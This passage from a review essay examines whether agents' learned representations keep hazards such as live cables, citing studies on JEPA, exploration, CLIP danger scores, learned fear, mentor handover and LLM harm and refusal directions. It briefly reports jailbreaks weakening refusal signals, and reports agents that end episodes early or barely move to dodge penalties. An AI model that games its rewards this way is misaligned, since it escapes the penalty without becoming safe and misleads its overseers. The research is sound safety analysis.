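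A simplified calculation helps show why JEPA might drop the patch. Let c be 1 or 0 for on or off, let p be the probability that c stays the same, and suppose the encoder writes c into one coordinate of the representation with strength w. Even the best prediction of that coordinate then has an average squared error of

w² · p(1 − p).

For a coin flip, p = 0.5 and the error is 0.25w². The encoder can remove this error by setting w to zero, and the background still provides enough variation to satisfy the penalty. With reconstruction, leaving out the patch increases the error, because the decoder then gets nine pixels wrong in every image.

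Pendharkar trained identical encoders with different objectives and fitted probes to read the patch from the representations they learned. To separate relevance to the reward from control by the agent, he also tested patches that had no effect on the reward and patches that the agent's actions controlled. The table shows probe accuracy averaged over three training runs, where guessing gives 0.50.

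| Training objective | Uncontrolled, sets reward | Uncontrolled, irrelevant | Controlled, sets reward | Controlled, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| JEPA that also receives the action | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| JEPA that also infers the action | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| JEPA with reward labels | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

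The JEPA encoders had not collapsed. By one measure, their representations still varied in about 40 independent directions, so they contained a lot of information about the background and almost none about the only thing that mattered. Pendharkar varied the size of the representation for both plain JEPA and the version with reward labels. Plain JEPA's accuracy rose only from 0.51 to 0.56 as the size grew from 16 to 1,024 numbers.

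A few reward labels improved accuracy a great deal. Accuracy was 0.72 with labels on 1% of the training steps and 0.77 with labels on 2%, or 400 of the 20,000 steps. The second figure was just above the 0.75 threshold that Pendharkar had chosen for counting the feature as kept. Full accuracy required labels on 5% of the steps.

Unpredictability may not be the whole explanation. Pendharkar expected every objective to keep a patch that the agent controls and that sets the reward, but JEPA lost this patch too, even when it received the action and could have predicted the patch's next value. Keeping a predictable feature does not raise the encoder's loss, but training may still not favor keeping it. However, in a separate test with larger images, JEPA kept the uncontrolled patch perfectly when the patch never changed.

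These results do not contradict the proof by Rakelly and colleagues that a predictive objective can give a representation that suffices for every reward. That guarantee can hold only where whatever determines the reward also carries information about what happens next. Successive coin flips share no information, so a representation without the patch does as well on a predictive objective as one with it.

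Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the opposite complaint about prediction in *Representation World Model*, arguing that it keeps information irrelevant to action. They train an encoder so that the right actions can be read off along a straight line between its representations of the current and goal images. On four simulated control tasks, their agents succeeded 98.25% of the time on average, a little better than earlier methods. Both complaints can be true of the same encoder, since the JEPA encoders' representations were full of information about irrelevant waves.

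Training a model to infer actions preserves a feature the agent can't control only if the actions depend on that feature. In Pendharkar's experiment, the learned representation lost the patch when the actions were random and kept it perfectly when most of them were correct. A robot trained on recordings of people steering carts around cables might therefore learn to represent cables, something it would not learn from its own random driving.

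Pendharkar's worlds are tiny and artificial, and he doesn't claim that large video models fail in this way. The remedy is limited even in his worlds, because reward labels restored only the patch that the reward depended on, and the same encoder dropped the irrelevant patches. Reward labels for parcels would therefore not make an encoder keep information about a cable that never delays a parcel.

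### Small, rare and unpredictable hazards

Training without a reward still favors some features over others. The agent keeps features based on properties such as how many pixels they cover or how regularly they change, and none of these properties measures harm.

A cable on the floor is predictable in Pendharkar's sense. If it has a 99.9% chance of still being there in the next image, the formula gives an error of only about 0.001w², so a predictive encoder could represent it with almost no increase in prediction error. Sparks from a damaged socket and an irregularly flashing warning light are more like the coin flip. An encoder might represent the cable well but leave out the sparks that show it is live.

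Reconstruction should handle sparks better but may still leave out small objects. The patch it kept covered 6% of the image, whereas the 80-pixel cable in the earlier example covers about 1%. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, masked reconstruction did well in games with large objects but worse than contrastive training in games with tiny ones. This may be because masking can hide a tiny object completely, leaving nothing nearby from which to infer it.

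The problem is worse for rare objects because training averages the error over all images. A decoder that misses the 80-pixel cable has a mean squared error of about 0.003 in that image. If cables appear in one training image in 10,000, the average error from missing them is about 0.0000003. The blurred carpet, with an error of 0.01 in every image, contributes about 35,000 times as much, so training will improve the carpet first.

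Engineers could combine several objectives so that the encoder keeps some of the information it would lose with only one. They could also show the encoder rare images more often, but only if they already know which images contain something dangerous.

### Where the agent goes

An agent's behaviour determines much of what it learns from. When Kim and colleagues replaced their mixture of good and bad play with more expert play, the networks did better in the original games but generalised less well to new ones. Experts tend to repeat the same successful patterns, so their recordings contain less variety.

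In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) studied this effect in a simulated bacterium that looks for food. At each step, it senses only whether it is facing towards or away from a chemical source. It can then run forward or tumble, which turns it in a random direction. It learns a small model of how each action changes what it senses.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing actions during learning. Some bacteria chose whatever their model predicted would lead towards the chemical, some chose whatever would teach them most about their actions, some combined the two aims, and some acted at random. All of them then used the combined rule to look for the source, so any difference in success came from what they had learned.

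The goal-seeking bacteria learned the least accurate models overall, but their models were the best at predicting the results of the actions they chose. This supports the case for goal-bound representations, since an agent has less need to predict the results of actions it never takes. But after 4,000 learning steps, 36% of these bacteria couldn't move towards the source, while every bacterium in the other three groups could. Extending the learning to 10,000 steps made no difference.

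Tschantz and colleagues call this failure a bad bootstrap. Suppose a bacterium is facing the source and wrongly believes that running has a 30% chance of keeping it that way, while tumbling has a 50% chance. It tumbles, finds that tumbling works about half the time, and tumbles again. Because it never runs, it never learns that running would nearly always work. A delivery robot that wrongly expected a side corridor to be slow could likewise avoid it and never learn what it is like, including any hazards there.

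The bacteria that combined both aims learned to find the source in the fewest steps. Their models were less accurate overall than those of the bacteria that explored at random or for information, because the bacteria with both aims stopped investigating an action once another clearly served their goal better. This saves time, but a robot that learned this way would not know about dangers away from its usual routes. The bacterium's world has only two sensations and two actions, so the 36% is weak evidence of how often larger agents would get stuck.

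A demanding task can itself lead an agent to explore widely. An agent that opens cupboards and moves things around, for example, sees far more of a kitchen than one that only drives through it. In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2021) trained agents to hide objects from each other in realistic simulated kitchens, using rewards from the game together with reward-free objectives. The agents' networks learned to represent facts such as how far away surfaces are and that a hidden object still exists. On several basic visual tasks in the simulator, they often did better than networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs.

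Designers can also reward curiosity directly, for example by rewarding an agent when it encounters something it fails to predict. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing random noise, which never becomes predictable. It would also have a reason to approach an exposed cable. Meinert and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents rewarded only for curiosity made progress in video games, partly because dying sent them back to the start, which they already knew well and found unrewarding. Those agents could die many times while learning to avoid death, but a robot may not survive its first mistake with a live cable.

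## From noticing something new to recognising a danger

A robot that may not survive touching a live cable has to recognise the danger before touching it, and a novelty score is not enough for this.

Novelty can be a poor guide to danger. Suppose that in a year of deliveries the robot meets 1,000 unfamiliar objects, 10 of them dangerous, and 90 familiar dangers, such as open stairwells. A perfect novelty detector raises an alarm for all 1,000 unfamiliar objects and nothing else. If the alarms are used as danger warnings, 990 of them are false, and the detector misses 90 of the 100 dangers. Engineers can't fix this by improving the novelty score, because it is already perfect.

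Novelty can still be a good reason for caution. Suppose the robot loses 1 point each time it stops and 1,000 points each time it drives over a dangerous object. If one unfamiliar object in 100 is dangerous, driving on loses 10 points on average, so the robot should stop for every unfamiliar object. If only one in 10,000 is dangerous, driving on loses 0.1 points on average, so the robot shouldn't stop. The right response depends on how often new things cause harm and how serious the harm is, and a novelty score doesn't measure either.

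### A known danger in a new place

A robot that learned from penalties to avoid stairwells in ten buildings may come across another stairwell in an eleventh. Only the location of that danger is new, whereas the robot's first live cable is a new kind of danger. The past penalties can prepare the robot for the new stairwell but not, by themselves, for the cable.

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested agents on familiar dangers in unfamiliar layouts. Their simplest world was a 5 × 5 grid with one goal square (reward 1) and one lava square (reward −1). The agents trained on a limited number of layouts and then had one attempt at each new layout. Standard DQN agents trained on 1,000 layouts still walked into the lava in some new ones.

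Two changes made this significantly less common. The first averaged the value estimates of nine separately trained networks. If eight networks value a step into the lava at −0.8 and the ninth values it at 0.9, the average is about −0.61, so the agent avoids a step it would have taken using the ninth network alone. The second added a "blocker", a classifier trained on the agent's own record of which actions had led straight into lava. When the blocker predicted a catastrophe, the agent had to try its next-best action. With more than 100 training layouts, agents with a blocker reached the goal less often than those without, possibly because it also blocked safe moves.

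In a simplified CoinRun, where lava was the only obstacle, combining five PPO agents did not significantly reduce deaths. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the reason is the delay between the fatal action and the death. In the grid, the fatal step leads straight into the lava, but in CoinRun the agent jumps, can't change course in the air and lands in the lava a few steps later. Disagreement between the agents' value estimates did help predict a death one step ahead, at least for agents trained on only ten levels. It helped less ten steps ahead, when there would have been more time to act.

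*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes a related method in which an agent first learns about catastrophic states in varied simulated environments. In a new environment where mistakes are dangerous, the agent then plans to avoid actions that could lead to such states. It had fewer failures and higher rewards than strong alternatives in tasks that included driving and handling objects.

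All these methods need catastrophes to learn from. A blocker trained on stairwells has no examples of dangerous cables.

### Danger scores from a vision-language model

One way to recognise a new kind of danger is to place it in a category already known to be harmful. If a robot identifies the dark line as a damaged electrical cable and has stored information that damaged cables can give shocks, it can recognise the danger without having encountered such a cable before. A model trained on large amounts of text and images might already contain that information.

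When the category is uncertain, the robot should average the harm over the possible labels, weighted by their probabilities, as the "fitness" strategy averages payoffs. For example, the model might assign a 70% probability to the line being a rope and 30% to it being a live cable. If driving over a live cable has a harm of 1,000 and driving over a rope has none, the average harm of driving on is 300, so the robot stops.

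Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, used a vision-language model to train simulated cars. The model, CLIP, converts images and sentences into lists of numbers, so that engineers can measure how well a sentence fits an image. The researchers compared each camera image with sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". If u is the average cosine similarity, the danger score is

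c = (u + 1) / 2.

CLIP's weights were kept fixed during training. The cars' policies never received the images, so CLIP could influence what a car learned but could not alert it to dangers on the road.

They built the score into PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that also limits a cost. In these simulators, cost arises when the car hits something. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, and the algorithm raises the multiplier λ when the average cost per episode, J, exceeds a budget d, here 25. With the danger score, the quantity that drives λ becomes

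g = (J − d) + η(c̄ − τ),

where c̄ is the average danger score, τ is a reference level of 0.5 and η is a small weight, usually 0.01. A separate score for safe-looking images adds a bonus to the reward.

In June 2026, Tetteh and Fleming claimed that this made training anticipatory. They showed one run in which the danger score rose several steps before a collision, and reported that λ rose noticeably faster with the danger term than without it. They also reported fewer catastrophes (episodes with more than four times the budgeted cost) in one setting of the driving simulator MetaDrive. They described the test scenarios as held out from training.

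In September, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about anticipation in their paper *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. They recorded 180 episodes from each of two policies on a racing track and tested whether CLIP's scores were higher in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision, which an AUROC above 0.5 would indicate. All 96 AUROCs were between 0.149 and 0.497, so the scores were lower before a collision. The number of steps since the start of the episode was a better predictor, with AUROCs of 0.512 to 0.614.

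The effect on λ was also negligible. The average danger score on the track was 0.624, so the danger term was 0.01 × (0.624 − 0.5), or about 0.0012. The median gap between cost and budget was 15.2, more than 12,000 times as large. Removing the term from the recorded updates changed λ by at most 0.00036 in any run.

Averaging a danger score discards its timing, so a better score would not have solved this problem. A score that is high for five steps before every crash has the same average as one that is high for five steps afterwards.

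The driving results changed too. This table gives the share of episodes that ended in catastrophe, first without CLIP and then with it.

| MetaDrive setting | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% → 35% | 14.0% → 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% → 26% | 26.0% → 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% → 31% | 31.6% → 19.4% |

In June, the clear improvement was on the medium setting, and Tetteh and Fleming attributed it to the advance warning that merging traffic gives. In September, the improvement was on the hard setting, with no detectable change on the medium one. They also found that two sets of runs with the same settings could differ by about 7 or 8 percentage points, so the precise figures are unreliable. The improvement on the hard setting may partly reflect less active driving, since 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost but very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

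The September paper also states that all the test scenarios came from the training pool. According to the June paper, MetaDrive chooses a scenario by dividing the test number by the pool size and taking the remainder. The pool was enlarged to 10,000 scenarios to keep the test scenarios separate, but the test numbers began at 10,000. That leaves a remainder of 0, so the first test would have used scenario 0 of the training pool.

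The later paper doesn't cite the earlier one, so it isn't presented as a correction. In effect, though, it replaces the claim of anticipation with a narrower one, that there were fewer catastrophes in one setting for reasons still unknown. Tetteh and Fleming did not measure whether CLIP's scores rose before collisions in MetaDrive, so anticipation there remains untested.

Both papers also include six runs that replaced the danger score with a novelty score from random network distillation. The average cost in these runs ranged from 29.8 to 86.9, all above the budget of 25. In June, Tetteh and Fleming concluded that safety improved because of the visual meaning of danger, and that general novelty was no substitute. In September, they noted that the novelty runs also lacked the reward bonus and the setting that adjusted it, so the comparison was not a fair test of novelty against danger.

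There are other reasons not to treat these runs as evidence against novelty. The detector received the car's 44 sensor readings, not its camera images, and its average score never exceeded 0.03, so it also had almost no effect on λ. The average cost was 62.4 on one track and 45.7 on the other, lower than the 67.9 and 55.8 for a baseline with neither score. That baseline used some different settings, but there is no sign in these figures that adding novelty made driving more dangerous.

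On the racing tracks, even a low cost score is weak evidence of safety, because the cars that moved least tended to hit the fewest barriers. None of the policies tested on the harder track completed any of its seven stages.

### Learned fear

People can learn to fear a hot stove from a parent's warning, without being burned. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to give an agent a similar way to learn. Their agent had to find a goal by walking along a simulated pavement. Stepping into the street ended the episode but carried no penalty, so the reward did not mark the street as dangerous.

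The researchers used examples to define danger. They recorded 38 sequences in which an agent approached the street within three actions and 38 in which it moved in other directions, then trained a network with a memory to distinguish the two. As the agent walked, the network compared the agent's last three images with the stored examples and estimated the probability that the agent was behaving dangerously. If the probability exceeded a threshold, the agent received a negative reward. Raising the threshold narrowed the agent's fear from anything resembling the examples to close matches only.

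Each version trained for 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

| Agent | Average length of an episode | Average reward from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 steps | 0 |
| Fear based on single images | 60.8 steps | 0.000 |
| Fear threshold of 0.25 | 128.7 steps | 0.001 |
| Fear threshold of 0.60 | 135.4 steps | 0.000 |
| Fear threshold of 0.95 | 108.0 steps | 0.001 |

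At the low and middle thresholds, the agents survived somewhat longer than the agent without fear. But they hardly ever reached the goal, whereas an earlier method that started from a known good policy had scored 0.769. Sanchez and colleagues say their agent can solve such environments, but these averages don't support that claim. They blame the failures on PPO's poor exploration. Longer survival is also weak evidence that an agent recognises danger, since an agent that stood still would survive all 150 steps.

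Fear based on single images made the agent less safe. The agent received a penalty at almost every step, averaging about 0.49. At that rate, staying alive for 150 steps would bring a total penalty of about 73, while walking into the street after ten steps would bring a total of about 5. Ending the episode early became the better choice, and the agent's episodes grew shorter. A robot with a badly adjusted fear of cables could similarly learn to do whatever stops the penalties soonest, even if that is dangerous.

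The method meets part of the need, because the agent learns fear from examples rather than from its own injuries. But someone has to know about the danger to provide the examples. If nobody has thought of exposed cables, the robot can fear them only by generalising from something else, such as recordings of approaches to damaged sockets. A low threshold makes such generalisation more likely, but it also makes the robot more likely to fear harmless objects. Sanchez and colleagues compare this effect to anxiety disorders, in which people associate danger with irrelevant features.

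### Caution without recognition

An agent could also avoid some new dangers without recognising them by handing control to someone else whenever it meets something sufficiently new. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe a theoretical agent that does this. It has access to one or more mentors, who may be people or trusted policies.

The name refers to the way the agent treats reward. Its actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it considers a very low reward, −L, possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose. At each step, the agent calculates the highest average future reward it can expect, giving later rewards less weight. If this value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.

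Even a small chance of disaster is enough to trigger the handover. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L at every step from now on, its value can be at most

1 − (L + 1)p.

With L = 1,000 and p = 0.2%, this is 1 − 1,001 × 0.002, or about −1.0, so the mentor takes over.

The agent finds disaster plausible in new situations because it considers every model of its surroundings that a computer program can describe, giving shorter programs more weight. Suppose one program predicts that corridors will stay harmless. Another makes the same predictions until a dark line first appears on the floor, and then predicts −L forever. Both programs fit every corridor without a line equally well, so past experience can't rule out the second one. If the second program is 8 bits longer, it has 1/256 of the weight of the first. If these were the only two programs, the agent would give disaster a probability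 of about 0.4% on seeing the line, which is more than enough for a handover.

If nothing bad happens while the mentor drives past the line, the agent can reject the second program and regain its confidence. The agent is therefore most cautious the first time an event occurs and becomes less cautious as the event recurs.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove a safety guarantee for any event E that a program can detect from the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If

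L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant, the agent's own policy will never be the first to cause E. Only a mentor can cause it first. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required L, so the guarantee is strongest for simple events. "The wheels touched something they have never touched before" may be simple to describe, but "a passer-by received a shock that the camera didn't show" may leave no trace in the agent's history at all.

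They also prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times. To learn from its mentors, the agent hands over control at random as well as when it meets something new. At step t, it starts a random handover with probability t^(−1/3), which lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. The share of time under mentor control approaches zero, but this can take very long. With γ = 0.99, the probability at step 1,000,000 is 1% and each handover lasts about 230 steps. The agent would act alone for about 100 steps between handovers, so the mentors would be in control about 70% of the time. At step 1,000,000,000,000, their share would still be about 4%.

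These results assume that the true surroundings are among the models the agent considers, that real rewards never fall below zero, and that the mentors never cause the harmful event. The mentors only need to know a safe action and don't have to recognise every danger. The agent is impossible to compute exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested an approximation. A practical version built on a neural network could lose information about the cable from its internal state, as the policies in earlier sections could. The theoretical agent avoids this problem because it keeps its whole history.

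The agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this can keep it from good outcomes that its mentors could not reach. They argue that in general environments, an agent can't guarantee safety without outside guidance and needs further assumptions to tell opportunities from dangers. Their agent is a reasonable choice where mentors are available and mistakes would be very harmful. This approach might require too many mentors in a building where hundreds of robots see a new poster every morning.

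### Harm and refusal in language models

Recognising a danger and responding to it can also be separate processes inside a model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, investigated this in language models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. Such a model might represent a request as harmful, or it might only have a state that produces a refusal. The second kind of state would be of little use for anything except refusing, much like the ant's response to oleic acid.

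The researchers examined three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and chat models add a few special tokens after the user's request to mark its end. The researchers recorded each model's internal state at the last token of the request and at the last special token. Both states can carry information about the whole request.

When the researchers removed the special tokens, the share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from 100% to 85.3% in one model, from 98% to 81.3% in another and from 96% to 58.9% in the third.

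To find out what the two states represented, the researchers needed cases in which harm and refusal disagreed. They first averaged the states for harmful requests that a model had refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it had accepted. They then took the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it had accepted and harmless ones it had refused, and calculated

s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless),

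where h is the state for a request and the two μ's are the averages. A positive s means that the state is closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the end of the request, the mistakes mostly grouped by harmfulness. A harmful request that the model accepted was, on average, closer to the other harmful requests than to the harmless ones. At the last special token, the mistakes grouped by the model's response, though in one model this pattern appeared only in the later layers. So the models could represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

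Grouping shows only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the states directly. They calculated a "harmfulness direction" by subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, and a "refusal direction" from the states at the last special token. Adding either direction to a harmless request could make a model refuse, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two directions.

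Zhao and colleagues followed a harmless request, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, by asking the model whether the request could cause harm. Normally the model answered no. It tended to answer yes when they added the harmfulness direction, but still tended to answer no when they added the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction therefore affected the model's judgement of harm as well as whether it helped, which is some evidence of a decoupled representation.

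Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, weakened the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal. Training a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its representation of harmfulness. The researchers used that representation to build a detector for unsafe requests, which performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained for the purpose. The harmfulness direction varied more between kinds of risk than the refusal direction did. The models thus seem to encode some information about the kind of harm, which isn't needed to refuse a request.

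All three models had been trained to refuse harmful requests, so these representations are not goal-independent in the sense of having formed without a goal. The models are also small and no longer recent. The requests came from public collections of recognised kinds of harm, so the experiments don't show how the models would represent a danger that nobody had described.

A harmful request also differs from a physical hazard. A robot told to deliver a parcel may have a live cable in its path, and a detector that checks only the instruction would miss it. The closest evidence for physical scenes is Vo and Phung's experiment with robot models, but much of the response they measured may have been to motion. If a robot's model did represent the cable as dangerous, engineers could connect that representation directly to the brakes, as Zhao and colleagues connected a representation of harmfulness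 to a detector. The engineers would first need to test it on hazards that neither they nor the model's training had covered.
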